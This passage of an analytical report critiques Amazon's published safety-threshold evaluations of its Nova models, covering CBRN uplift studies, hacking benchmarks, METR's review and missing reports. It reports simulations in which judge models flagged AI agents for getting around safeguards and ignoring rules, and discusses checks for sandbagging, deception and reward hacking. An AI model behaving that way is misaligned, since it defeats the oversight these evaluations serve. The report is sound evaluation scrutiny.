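- In a repair task, Premier had to fix a language model with a deliberately damaged component. It reasoned its way to the layout of the damaged model but submitted something that crashed during scoring.
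- In an optimisation task, it had to speed up a training program without changing the results. It made several sensible changes and ran into errors. Krishna and colleagues give no score.
- In a rewriting task, it had to rebuild a model using only a short list of permitted operations. After several failed attempts it produced a version that ran, but performed no better than the starting point.

These results would disappoint a company trying to sell Premier as an engineer, and Krishna and colleagues kindly describe the failures as "opportunities" for further improvement. For safety purposes, though, the failures are reassuring. The threshold requires a model that fully replaces human researchers, and Premier could not reliably finish small, well-defined tasks. Amazon's verdict that Premier falls below this threshold is the best supported of its three.

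Amazon also built simulations to look for bad behaviour by groups of AI agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own with access to tools. In each of 100 rounds, an attacking model created a scenario in an area such as cybersecurity or data science, and several copies of the tested model worked together or competed towards a research goal. A panel of judge models checked each copy for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the simulation's rules, then scored it from -2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe).

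The judges flagged 32.2% of the Premier agents, against 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents. At least one flag appeared in 56% of Premier's scenarios and 33% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier can handle more complex interactions and is therefore more likely to do things that judges flag. They add that, on review, none of the behaviour crossed the critical thresholds.

That reassurance means very little, because the threshold for automated research concerns how much of a researcher's job a model can do. An agent could ignore every rule in the simulation and still not cross it. The Framework has no threshold for models that evade control, so a near doubling in the share of flagged agents could not have affected the verdict, whatever its cause. Most of the flags may be false alarms, since judge models make mistakes. Krishna and colleagues don't say how many held up on review,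 which would have been useful to know. Amazon built the test to find agents that get around safeguards, and it presumably learned something about its new model when the rate nearly doubled from the previous one.

METR reviewed both sets of results. It read the full records of six RE-Bench tasks, rescored them by hand, and found that each of Premier's solutions either did not work or fell well short of the reference solution. It saw no sign of abilities hidden behind refusals. It found no early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) in the simulation logs. It concluded that Premier had not crossed the threshold and that better prompting or modest extra training would probably not change this.

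Amazon's runtime filters were active throughout the simulations, so METR recommended repeating some of the probes with the safeguards disabled to rule out "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's own evaluation reports as of late 2026, and none covers an Amazon model. Neither that list nor Stanford's entry mentions a repeat of the probes before AWS retired Premier on 14 September 2026, though Amazon may have run one privately.

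### Can a filtered test find a model's limits?

METR's advice points to a problem with much of the report. Amazon promises maximal capability evaluations in the Framework, and the Frontier Model Forum brief it cites for the term describes these as evaluations done before developers add guardrails. But Amazon tested Premier with at least some of its protections on. METR noted active filters in the simulations, a filter blocked one of the hacking attempts, and Premier refused or deflected 35% of the Nemesys prompts.

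The Framework's procedure depends heavily on whether a model couldn't do a task or a filter stopped it, though the difference hardly matters to a customer in ordinary use.

Suppose a model raises novices' scores on a weapons planning exercise from 30 to 60 without filters, but only to 35 with them. If Amazon first tests the model unfiltered, it finds a 30-point gain, and its testers report to senior leadership. Amazon then adds the filters as a required protection and finds a 5-point gain when it retests, and the executives decide whether to launch. If Amazon leaves the filters on for the first test, the testers find a 5-point gain, conclude that the model is below the threshold, and don't have to tell the executives. Customers might get the same product either way, but in the second case nobody at Amazon knows that only the filters keep the model below the threshold. A manager who loosens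 them six months later, because pharmacists complain about blocked questions, has no reason to ask for a safety review.

Someone who stole the weights would run the model without the filters, so testing with the filters on can't show whether the weights need the Security Measures that Amazon promises for models past a threshold.

Amazon could reasonably reply that Premier ran only on its servers, so an ordinary attacker would have faced the filters too. The Frontier Model Forum's brief partly supports this, since one of its example attackers is someone abusing a hosted model. The Forum's guidance from 22 April 2025, eight days before Premier's launch, also accepts that some attackers will have only easily available tools. But such attackers still try to get around the protections. In the same guidance, the Forum warns that standard safety training masks abilities that even poorly resourced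 people can reach with well-known tricks, so it describes keeping "low-refusal" versions of a model for testing. To use this defence, Amazon would need to show that its testers tried as hard to get past the filters as a determined customer would. Krishna and colleagues don't show that for the Nemesys prompts or the scored challenges.

The other reply is that the filters made no real difference, because Premier wasn't capable enough for them to hide much. I find this persuasive for RE-Bench. Filters against weapons and hacking are unlikely to interfere when a model is repairing training code, and METR found no abilities masked by refusals. The reply is also fairly persuasive for the biology knowledge test, because a model that refused often could not have scored 0.84.

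It's harder to apply to the hacking tests, because Krishna and colleagues themselves suggest that safety training explains several of the failures, which they present as a strength. If they are right, the flat scores reflect Premier's restraint and leave its ability unknown. But they may be wrong, because Premier behaved in much the same way on the RE-Bench tasks, where it diagnosed the problem well and then failed to finish, even though those tasks involved nothing dangerous. So inability may explain the hacking results too, which would support Amazon's verdict but undercut its praise for the guardrails. Rerunning the forty challenges on a version of Premier with the filters off and the refusals trained out would have largely settled the question, and only Amazon could have done that.

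By the definition Amazon cites, the hacking tests and the simulations were not maximal capability evaluations, and the Nemesys study was at best a partial one. None of this work was a proper safeguards evaluation either, which would require comparing the model with and without its protections, or at least systematically trying to break them. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon no point for disclosing the effect of its mitigations, because Amazon had disclosed nothing about it. The closest thing to a published safeguards result is a poor one, the Nemesys finding that Premier answered 61% of the prompts it should have refused.

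The Framework promises a safeguards evaluation for every frontier model before deployment, although Amazon can argue that it did not have to apply any safeguards to a model below the thresholds. Krishna and colleagues also base their conclusion on "the current mitigation stack", by which they mean refusals, filters and monitoring.

### "External reviewers concur"

Krishna and colleagues write in their introduction that external reviewers "concur that the model remains safe for public release". But the two outside reviewers assessed different things and reached different conclusions.

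Amazon reports that METR agreed Premier had not crossed the threshold for automated research, one of the three thresholds. Nemesys found that Premier had an ability needed to breach the CBRN threshold for biology, which is closer to a warning than to an endorsement. Krishna and colleagues quote no statement from Nemesys that the model was safe to release. There was no external reviewer for offensive cyber operations.

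On a more generous reading, Nemesys and METR may have cleared Premier in private, since Krishna and colleagues write that they share prompts and outputs with assessors to obtain a final judgement on whether a model is safe for release. If so, it's odd that Amazon published Nemesys's much more qualified finding and left out the clearance. In April, Amazon had described its work with Nemesys and then immediately reported that the CBRN assessments placed Premier below the threshold, so readers would have assumed that Nemesys agreed. They could not find out what Nemesys had concluded for 68 days.

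Krishna and colleagues also call the two organisations "independent auditors". An auditor usually chooses what to examine and can publish an adverse opinion, but by Amazon's account, METR reviewed logs and outputs that Amazon had selected as representative. METR had earlier objected to the label for its work on GPT-4 and Claude, saying that confidentiality agreements bound it, that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and that nobody had formally expected its findings to inform the decision to deploy. The terms for Premier may have been better, but Amazon has not disclosed them, and Stanford CRFM withheld a point for that reason.

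Amazon told the Stanford index that it contracts and pays its external evaluators, including METR, but METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses free access to their models. METR also says it previously partnered with Amazon to pilot risk assessments. METR is the better authority on its own income, and Amazon probably wrote one sentence to cover several firms.

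## Nova 2 Lite, December 2025 to January 2026: a finding on radiological weapons

Amazon released its next general-purpose model, Nova 2 Lite, on 2 December 2025, seven months after Premier. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced that Lite was available to customers that day, while the more capable Nova 2 Pro was available only as a preview. Despite its name, Lite scored 79.6% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in Amazon's launch figures, compared with about 57% for Premier. It also cost about a seventh as much to use as Premier.

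The threshold report on Lite is dated 27 January 2026, 56 days after general availability, compared with 68 days for Premier. As with Premier, Amazon gave its conclusion in the launch documents and its evidence later. The delay mattered more for Lite because the later report included a finding about radiological weapons that the launch documents had left out.

### What customers read in December

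In its launch-day technical report, Amazon named its benchmarks and outside assessors, gave no scores for dangerous capabilities, and placed Nova 2 below all three thresholds. The CBRN weapons conclusion was provisional. Amazon wrote that "while we continue our assessments", current evaluations with Nemesys Insights put Nova 2 below the threshold. Amazon was firmer in its service card for customers, AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, where it reported "no indications" that the model increased access to information about CBRN threats compared with internet searches, science articles and paid experts.

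Eight weeks later, Krishna and colleagues at Amazon reported that Nemesys had found a "meaningful" gain from using the model to plan radiological attacks. They don't date the study. If Nemesys had the result by 2 December, Amazon omitted it from two documents and told customers nearly the opposite in one of them. If the result came later, Amazon sold Lite for some weeks before its largest weapons study was complete, although it promises in its Framework to complete these evaluations before deployment. The phrase about continuing assessments makes the later date more likely.

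Amazon has a partial defence in each case. Nemesys may have finished a smaller round of tests before launch, which would arguably satisfy the Framework. The service card's sentence is about access to information, and the people in the study may have planned better using facts that were already public, though few customers would read "no indications" that narrowly.

### Nearly 800 participants and one paragraph

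For Premier, three experts had graded answers to 120 prompts. For Lite, Nemesys ran what Krishna and colleagues call a "large-scale, independent uplift study" with nearly 800 participants. That is very large for this field. The biggest public randomised trial of AI help in hands-on work of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants. Amazon's team had promised in the Premier report that its CBRN studies would become more rigorous, and they did at least become larger.

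Nemesys concluded that Lite was below "the overall CBRN threshold". For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it found the model below the risk threshold. For radiological weapons, it found that help from the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its safety filters and adding monitoring for the relevant topics.

Krishna and colleagues cover all of this in one paragraph, which doesn't give the size of the gain, describe the comparison group, or explain who the participants were or how Nemesys scored the plans. They call the work an uplift study in one sentence and a red-teaming exercise in the next, although everyone in a red-teaming exercise normally has the model. Their reference to a gain from "model assistance" suggests that some participants worked without the model.

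Without a reported effect size, even the reassuring results are hard to interpret. Suppose Nemesys split 800 people evenly into eight groups of 100, one with the model and one without it for each of the four weapon types. If individual scores typically varied by about 15 points, the study would reliably detect an average gain of about 6 points but would often miss a smaller one. "Below the risk threshold" for chemical weapons could then mean no gain, a gain of 4 points that the study couldn't separate from noise, or a larger gain that Nemesys judged acceptable.

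The radiological finding might also be a fluke. Four separate comparisons at the usual 5% significance level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Repeating the radiological part would be a good way to check.

The tools available to the comparison group matter as much as the numbers. If its members had only a search engine, any good chatbot might have given them the same gain. If they could use rival chatbots, Lite added something to the best public tools, which is much closer to the wording of the threshold.

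Effect sizes and study designs do not teach anyone to build a weapon, though Amazon could reasonably worry about publishing too much on this subject. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports both for a study of eight sets of biology tasks. The control group could not use any language model, including the AI summaries in search results, and the longest tasks had a limit of up to 13 hours. Access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper also reports the uncertainty around this result and leaves out operational detail.

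Amazon's filters seem to have been on during the Nemesys study. Krishna and colleagues write that the results for the other three weapon types confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which would make sense only if those systems were running. If so, Nemesys measured the model roughly as customers receive it, and was closer to a safeguards evaluation than to a maximal capability evaluation. The radiological gain would then have appeared despite Amazon's safeguards at the time, and how much Lite would help with the filters off would remain unknown for all four weapon types.

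### Did the Framework work, or did an average hide the problem?

Read charitably, this is how a safety policy should work. Amazon paid for a large test, the testers found a specific weakness, and Amazon strengthened its protections and disclosed the weakness. A company determined to look good could have left out the sentence about radiological weapons without any outsider noticing.

However, much of this went beyond what the Framework requires. The Framework obliges Amazon to add safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, so Amazon deserves credit for adding them to a model it had judged to be below one. But this also meant the fix fell outside the procedure for dangerous models, in which senior leaders approve the safeguards and Amazon then tests whether they work. Krishna and colleagues mention neither step.

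On a harsher reading, Amazon or Nemesys softened the threshold by averaging results across weapon types, although help with any one type is enough to cross it. Krishna and colleagues give separate verdicts for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only their "overall" verdict covers radiological weapons. One would expect this pattern if three weak results had outweighed a strong one.

A more innocent explanation is probably the right one. A better plan does not supply radioactive material or the skill to handle it, and Nemesys found the gain in the scientific and technical parts of the plans, which suggests that other parts improved less or not at all. Amazon therefore had a respectable reason to place Lite below the threshold without averaging anything, but Krishna and colleagues don't give it. They write instead that the model "does not enable material uplift for weaponization",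 apparently treating the gain as meaningful but not material.

Stating the radiological verdict separately, with the reason for it, would have settled the matter in a sentence or two.

Neither reading explains why the January report and the service card describe no re-test, though Amazon may have run one privately. Without published results, nobody outside the company can tell how much the new filters reduced the radiological gain. Amazon could have repeated only the radiological part with the new filters on and compared the results, without needing another 800 people.

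Filters alone may not be enough. AWS writes in the service card that Nova's guardrails are intended only for the 15 languages the model is optimised for, while Lite supports over 200. AWS also makes customers who fine-tune Lite responsible for testing their own versions and adding suitable guardrails. According to the card, Bedrock's abuse detection is fully automated, with no human review of what customers type, so the added monitoring presumably works the same way.

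Amazon published no radiological result for Premier, which it kept selling until September 2026. Premier was much weaker at science and may not have given such help. Krishna and colleagues do not mention whether the stronger filters also covered Premier.

### A virology score above the experts

Amazon's automated CBRN tests cover only biology and chemistry, so they could not have caught the radiological gain. On the four tests carried over from Premier, Lite came within two points of Premier on three and scored higher on the fourth, hazardous chemistry, with 0.71 against 0.66. Amazon reported Lite's best result across its reasoning settings, which is the right choice for finding the most a model can do. In a new test with drawings of 105 chemicals, Lite's accuracy in identifying and discussing them fell between that of the two older models, and it handled dangerous questions more safely than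 Premier.

On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures the ability to fix problems in complex laboratory work with viruses, Lite scored 29%, Premier 30% and Nova Pro 15%. Krishna and colleagues note that expert virologists average 22.1%, even with internet access, but do not comment on Lite and Premier, Amazon's newer models, outscoring them.

That comparison is fair only if the models and the experts took the same test. Zhang and colleagues describe the demanding format the experts faced. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. The full test has 322 questions, some with images, and according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), the experts answered questions in their own sub-specialties.

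Krishna and colleagues do not give the format or number of questions they used. Other developers have been more precise. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) specifies a subset of 101 text-only questions.

If Amazon had turned VCT into an ordinary multiple-choice exam with four or five options, blind guessing would score 20 to 25%, and Lite's 0.29 would be unimpressive. In the experts' format, a guess has at best a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Amazon probably used the experts' format, because Nova Pro's 0.15 would be worse than guessing on a four- or five-option exam, although a model that refused many questions could also score that low. The strength of the result also depends on how many questions Amazon used. On all 322, Lite's margin of error would be about 5 points, and its 7-point lead over the experts would look real. On a subset of about 100, the margin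 would be about 9 points, and the lead could be luck.

Even a real lead would not put Lite over the threshold, which counts only the help a model gives beyond what is already public. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that OpenAI's o3, released before Lite, scored 43.8% on VCT, so anyone looking for virology advice already had a better source. The moving baseline favours Amazon here, but this result follows from the Framework as written.

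A model's score is an uncertain guide to what a person could do with it. In two studies, novices gained much more from AI on written problems than in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored 0.051 on VCT with the internet alone and 0.277 with AI models, which was higher than the expert average. Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off, and half had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

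So few people finished this trial that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and the AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, the models were chosen for their strength on biology benchmarks, and very few novices became competent virologists with their help. That supports Amazon's verdict on biological weapons. It is less reassuring about radiological weapons, which require different materials and skills, and for which Amazon cites no comparable trial.

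### "A 7.5% uplift" in hacking

Amazon tested hacking ability with Cybench, a set of forty capture-the-flag challenges. The model gets a series of smaller questions that lead towards the solution in guided mode, and only the challenge in unguided mode. The January report also gives the Premier scores, which the July report had shown only on a chart.

| Model | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
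| Nova Premier | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| Nova 2 Lite | 10% (4 of 40) | 15% (6 of 40) |

Krishna and colleagues describe Lite's improvement as "a 7.5% performance uplift", which makes the change sound trivial. Both scores rose by 7.5 percentage points, whereas a 7.5% improvement on 2.5% would bring the score to only about 2.7%. Lite solved four times as many challenges as its predecessors without guidance, and twice as many with it. These ratios are more useful to a safety team tracking how fast an ability grows.

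The counts are very small, though, so the ratio is unreliable too. If Lite and Nova Pro were equally capable, a gap as wide as one solved challenge against four would still occur about one time in three. Even with guidance, Lite failed 34 of the 40 challenges, and its gains were mostly on those rated easy or very easy. The threshold describes discovering new high-value vulnerabilities, which is much harder.

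As with Premier, Krishna and colleagues present some of the failures as good behaviour, writing that Nova's abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". Their own examples suggest that Lite lacked the skill. In one challenge, it understood much of a program but answered that the program used 4 bytes to store a list, when the right answer was 8. This helps Amazon's case, since a model that can't write an exploit is safer than one that can but declines to.

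The human-led tests used Hack The Box, a commercial training platform where people practise breaking into realistic networks. Amazon built an agent around Lite and first had it work on these networks alone. Where it failed, testers gave it more context, and in the last phase a person worked alongside it. Amazon used private challenges so that the model could not have seen the solutions in training. It separately tested whether Lite could write malicious software that gets past modern defences. This set-up was more realistic than any Amazon described for Premier.

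Krishna and colleagues give a figure for only one result, a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" in cloud security testing. This could mean that Lite made human testers up to 10% better, which would be a small effect, or that Lite came within 10% of what human testers achieve, which would be remarkable for a cheap model. The word "marginal" suggests the first meaning, but they do not explain the baseline or give the number of challenges or testers.

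They also don't describe any test in which Lite searched real software for unknown flaws. Amazon's security staff had at least tested Premier on old versions of open-source programs. They don't name an outside reviewer for the hacking tests either. Even so, the low Cybench scores make Amazon's verdict believable.

### What METR saw this time

Amazon again used RE-Bench to test automated research, and Lite performed far below what replacing a research team would require. Krishna and colleagues describe the same three tasks as for Premier. Lite tried to repair a damaged model by copying in parts of the wrong size. It sped up a training program after some trial and error. In the third task, it tried many designs for a model but overlooked the training that a valid submission needed.

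METR's verdict on Lite appears in its own words, whereas Amazon only paraphrased its verdict on Premier. METR believed that Lite did not cross the threshold, based "primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us", meaning RE-Bench transcripts and scores from standard benchmarks. Amazon also gave METR information that helped it rule out "severe under-elicitation", a failure to draw out most of what a model can do. This leaves room for milder under-elicitation, but that would not close so large a gap.

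Amazon also gave METR information that put an upper limit on how long the company had used Lite internally before release. The Framework has no rule about internal use, so METR's review covered a risk that Amazon's policy leaves out.

In other respects, METR reported less work on Lite than Krishna and colleagues described for Premier. Its statement mentions no rescoring by hand, no logs from Amazon's simulations of AI agents, and no repeat of the probes with the safeguards off, though METR may have done more than it described in that one paragraph. In both reviews it worked mainly from material Amazon provided, and neither account describes METR running its own tests.

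The January report gives no simulation results, although Amazon listed simulation tests among its evaluations of Nova 2 in its launch report, and Krishna and colleagues mention "multi-agent stress tests" in their introduction. The figure for Lite would have shown whether the rise in flagged agents from Nova Pro to Premier continued in a model that was better at science, cheaper and meant for much wider use.

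## Nova releases without a threshold report of their own

Amazon has published threshold reports on only two Nova models, Premier and Nova 2 Lite. It has released at least eleven other models and two related services under the Nova name. The missing reports matter more for some of these releases than for others. A model that turns documents into search data does not need a weapons study, but one of the eleven is the strongest Nova model Amazon has announced.

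### What Amazon disclosed in December 2024

Amazon launched the first five Nova models on 3 December 2024, six months after it signed the Seoul commitments and two months before it published the Framework. It had not yet set any thresholds to report results against. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, the technical report Amazon published that month, says the company brought in outside testers because of the voluntary AI safety commitments it had made to the White House before Seoul, and names four testing groups.

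- ActiveFence, a content moderation company, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories, on subjects such as hate speech and extremism.
- Deloitte asked 30 questions related to biological weapons. Its staff judged the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to someone with harmful aims, then pressed further wherever the first answer looked worrying.
- The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the models on 39 hazardous chemicals, including chemical warfare agents. It also sent 1,810 prompts about the hazard ratings of 362 common chemicals.
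- Nemesys Insights covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Eight experts in two teams spent a six-hour planning cycle on two scenarios, one about a radioactive source and one about smuggling enriched uranium. Nemesys followed this with scored prompts and uplift studies.

Amazon describes the methods more fully here than it did for some later models, but it gives almost no results. The closest it comes is saying that accuracy on the hazard ratings was "consistent" whether the testers asked in one message or several, without giving the figure. It also doesn't specify which of the five models each group tested. It covers its own hacking tests in half a sentence and mentions METR only as a new partner.

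The missing Nemesys results became more important when Nemesys later found that Nova 2 Lite gave a meaningful gain in planning radiological attacks. If Nemesys had already run uplift studies on radiological scenarios in 2024, Amazon may know whether the first Nova models gave a similar gain. Customers can't tell, and Amazon still sells Micro, Lite and Pro.

In its December 2024 text, Amazon described the 30 questions as a test of "an LLM's scientific knowledge", and it used nearly the same phrase for Premier in April 2025. Amazon probably reused the older description, which makes it less certain that Deloitte tested Premier at all.

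Amazon also describes its testing in the service cards it writes for customers. One passage in Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its entry in the OECD's reporting scheme, appears to come from one of these cards, because it still contains the words "In this service card". The passage lists benchmarks on public and private data, human grading, and automated and manual red teaming, again without results.

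This was acceptable under the promises in force at the time. The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain how outsiders take part in testing, and Amazon did so. The only figures on Nova Pro's dangerous capabilities came later, when Krishna and colleagues used it as the comparison model in the Premier and Nova 2 Lite reports.

### The releases and their published tests

The table below covers everything found under the Nova name up to December 2026. "None found" means that a search of the preprint site where Amazon posted both threshold reports found no others from November 2025 onwards. For the period before that, Krishna and colleagues mention only the Premier report as a predecessor to their own. Amazon may have run tests that it did not publish, or published them elsewhere.

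AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the retirement dates for Canvas, Reel and the first Sonic. *Nova (Amazon)*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru, dates the first Sonic to April 2025 and the embeddings model to October 2025. Poccia's launch post on the AWS News Blog lists Omni, Forge and Act alongside Nova 2 Lite. AWS's April 2026 list of Amazon models on Bedrock includes neither Pro nor Omni.

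| Release | Launched | Status by December 2026 | Published safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | 3 December 2024 | Generally available | Outside CBRN tests described, without results |
| Nova Canvas and Reel | 3 December 2024 | Retired 30 September 2026 | Covered by the same technical report |
| Nova Sonic (speech) | April 2025 | Retired 14 September 2026 | No threshold report found |
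| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | Retired 14 September 2026 | Threshold report, July 2025 |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | October 2025 | On Bedrock in April 2026 | No threshold report found |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | Generally available | Threshold report, January 2026 |
| Nova 2 Sonic (speech) | 2 December 2025 | Generally available | Service card; no threshold report found |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2 December 2025 | Preview; no notice of general availability found | Launch-day verdict on Nova 2; no threshold report found |
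| Nova 2 Omni | December 2025 | Preview; little new development | Launch-day verdict on Nova 2; no threshold report found |
| Nova Act (agents) | December 2025 | Generally available | Amazon calls the Nova 2 Lite results "indicative" |
| Nova Forge (custom training) | December 2025 | Still maintained in July 2026 | No threshold report found |
| Nova 2.5 Sonic (speech) | By 22 October 2026 | In Amazon's range | No threshold report found |

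### A promise tied to general availability

In the Nova 2 Lite report, Krishna and colleagues promised that Amazon would publish safety reports on other follow-up models in the Nova family "as they are made generally available". By December 2026, no such report had been found. Whether Amazon broke the promise depends on which models reached general availability.

Nova 2.5 Sonic is the clearest candidate for a missing report, since it joined the range months after the promise. Nova 2 Sonic is less clear because AWS released it on the same day as Nova 2 Lite, eight weeks before Krishna and colleagues made the promise. Amazon could say that the promise covers only later launches, but that would be a strange reason for skipping Nova 2 Sonic, because the Framework already applied to models released in December 2025.

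Being a speech model is a weak reason for Sonic not to have this kind of report, though Amazon might also offer it. A model that holds a spoken conversation can explain things, answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes, which is close to the "interactive instruction" in the CBRN threshold. AWS also lists the same conversation length limit for Nova 2 Sonic as for Nova 2 Lite, about a million tokens (words or parts of words). If Sonic is much worse at science than Lite, as it may well be, a page of benchmark scores would be enough to show it.

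The promise has not applied to Pro or Omni, because neither appears to have become generally available. In December 2025 AWS called Pro "our most intelligent model" and offered it only as a preview, and a web search found no later notice of general availability. Omni seems unlikely to get a general release, since it was among the models that lost most of their development staff and computing in July 2026, although eWeek noted that Amazon had announced no date for switching it off. Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, listed Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act as the products Amazon would keep maintaining. Pro is not on that list or among the models that lost staff and computing.

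Amazon did not fulfill the promise for any of the follow-up models, but it probably broke it only for the speech models. The promise's wording is the larger problem, because it makes publication depend on a sales decision, and a company can leave a model in preview for as long as it likes. Amazon published detailed evidence on the cheaper Nova 2 model, but only its conclusion about the family that includes the stronger one.

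Amazon's previews were less contained than the word suggests, though Amazon could reasonably reply that a preview reaches few people and that it can end one at any time. Customers had to ask their AWS account team for access to Omni, which gave Amazon some chance to vet them, but AWS also offered early access to every Nova Forge customer, according to *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025). According to *Amazon Steps Forward*, Amazon offered the Pro preview as a teacher for distillation, so a preview customer could pass some of Pro's abilities on to a smaller model and use that model widely.

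The promise also covers only "the Nova family". In July 2026 Li reported that Amazon's next flagship might still carry the Nova name. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the model Amazon unveiled in December was called Ergo, so the promise does not cover it by name.

### Are the Nova 2 Lite results "indicative" for Nova Act?

Nova Act is a service for building agents that operate websites and other software by filling in forms and clicking buttons as a person would. Because it runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, Krishna and colleagues write that their tests of Lite are "also indicative" of Act's model.

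For CBRN weapons, Lite's scores on hazardous knowledge should be a fair guide to Act's, because training a model to use web pages more dependably is unlikely to teach it much chemistry. The radiological finding presumably applies to Act too, as does the need for the stronger filters Amazon added in response. Krishna and colleagues don't mention whether those filters also protect Act.

The claim is weaker for hacking, because Lite's main limitation there was failing to finish attacks, though it often saw what was wrong with a system. It did better when testers led it through the steps. An agent product needs the ability Lite lacked. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task in about 11% of attempts. If further training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task in about 60% of attempts, even if it has learned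 nothing new about the subject.

One of Lite's best results also came on the kind of task closest to Act's work. In a practice challenge built around a website, Lite got all four steps right, reading the site's code to find hidden addresses and using them to unlock a restricted function. A version trained to work through websites might do even better on such tasks, but it would still be a long way from finding valuable new flaws in real software, so Act is probably below the cyber threshold. Amazon's evidence for this is indirect, though. Its team had already set up the forty hacking challenges and could have tested Act's model on them directly with little extra work.

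"Indicative" is a lower standard than the assessment of "every release" that Krishna and colleagues call for in the same paragraph. Nova Act is a release with its own name, customers and modified model, and METR's statement covers only Nova 2 Lite.

### Nova Forge and models that Amazon never sees

The Framework works best when Amazon finishes a model, tests it, and then sells that same model to everyone. With Nova Forge, customers instead take a partly trained Nova model, known as a checkpoint, and continue training it on their own data. Amazon's tests of Nova did not cover the resulting models.

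In its G7 report, Amazon says it controls how a Nova model behaves mainly through the data it trains on and the filters that screen prompts and answers. It says it trains a model to meet its safety goals after the initial training on large amounts of text. Forge gives customers some control over the training data, and a customer who starts from an early enough checkpoint may also be working with a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

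A drug company could train a Nova checkpoint on twenty years of its own laboratory records to make it better at working out why experiments fail. The new model could be much better at this than Nova 2 Lite, and Amazon's published biology scores would no longer describe it. If it crossed the CBRN threshold, Amazon might not know, and the drug company would not have signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon promises to re-test its models before major updates that could meaningfully improve them, but in this case the customer would make the update.

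Most companies that pay for such a service are ordinary businesses with lawyers and reputations to protect, which reduces the risk. A private model used by forty chemists is also far less dangerous than one open to the public. Testing each customer's model would require Amazon to inspect trade secrets, which many customers would refuse to allow.

Testing the checkpoint is more practical. The Frontier Model Forum brief that Amazon cites in the Framework allows testers to train a model further on a dangerous task before they measure it. Amazon could give its own red team the tools and budget of a typical Forge customer and ask it to build the most dangerous biology model it can. If that model stayed below the threshold, customers' models probably would too, unless a customer had unusual data or much more computing power. Krishna and colleagues do not describe such a test for Nova 2 Lite.

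Amazon describes some general protections for customised models. Its Nova 2 Lite service card requires customers to test their own versions, and Amazon can keep its filters and automated abuse detection around customised models that run on its servers. It may also impose stricter conditions on Forge customers through its contracts. But Amazon promises in the Framework to find out what a model can do before anyone uses it, and making customers responsible does not fulfil that promise.

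### Could Amazon say these are not frontier models?

Amazon has never defined "frontier model" in the Framework, so it could argue that the Framework doesn't cover smaller or derived Nova models. That is clearly right for some releases. Nova Multimodal Embeddings converts text, images and sound into numbers for search engines and cannot give anyone instructions, while Canvas and Reel make pictures and short videos.

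The argument also has some merit for the December 2024 models. Amazon's paper *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* reports scores on the GPQA science test of 46.9% for Nova Pro, 48.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 58.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. Pro was therefore roughly level with GPT-4o and well behind Claude. The Seoul definition covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Amazon could fairly have left out Pro, and had an even stronger case for leaving out Micro.

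The defence also has a good technical version. If the strongest model in a generation is below a threshold, the weaker ones almost certainly are too, and testing each of them would waste money. On this reasoning, the Premier report also covers Micro, Lite and Pro from the first generation. But a safe result for a weaker model is little evidence about a stronger one, and in the Nova 2 generation Amazon published a report on Lite and none on Pro.

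Amazon's own wording also makes the defence hard to use. In the G7 report, Amazon wrote of its Nova models in general, "We evaluate these models against these thresholds". AWS recommends Nova 2 Lite for "simple automation" and customer support, but Krishna and colleagues call it "frontier-scale". The title of the launch post for Forge, as Poccia lists it, includes the phrase "Build your own frontier models using Nova". Amazon can't easily advertise Forge as a way to make frontier models and then exclude those models from a frontier model policy on the grounds that they are derivatives.

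Nova 2 Pro is neither small nor derived from another model. *Amazon Steps Forward* reports that in Amazon's own tests, the preview did as well as or better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks. The publisher discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 about two months earlier, so Pro came closer to the Seoul definition than Nova 2 Lite did. The only reason Amazon could give for not publishing a threshold report on Pro is that it never put the model on general sale.

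## Ergo, the model whose weights Amazon gave away

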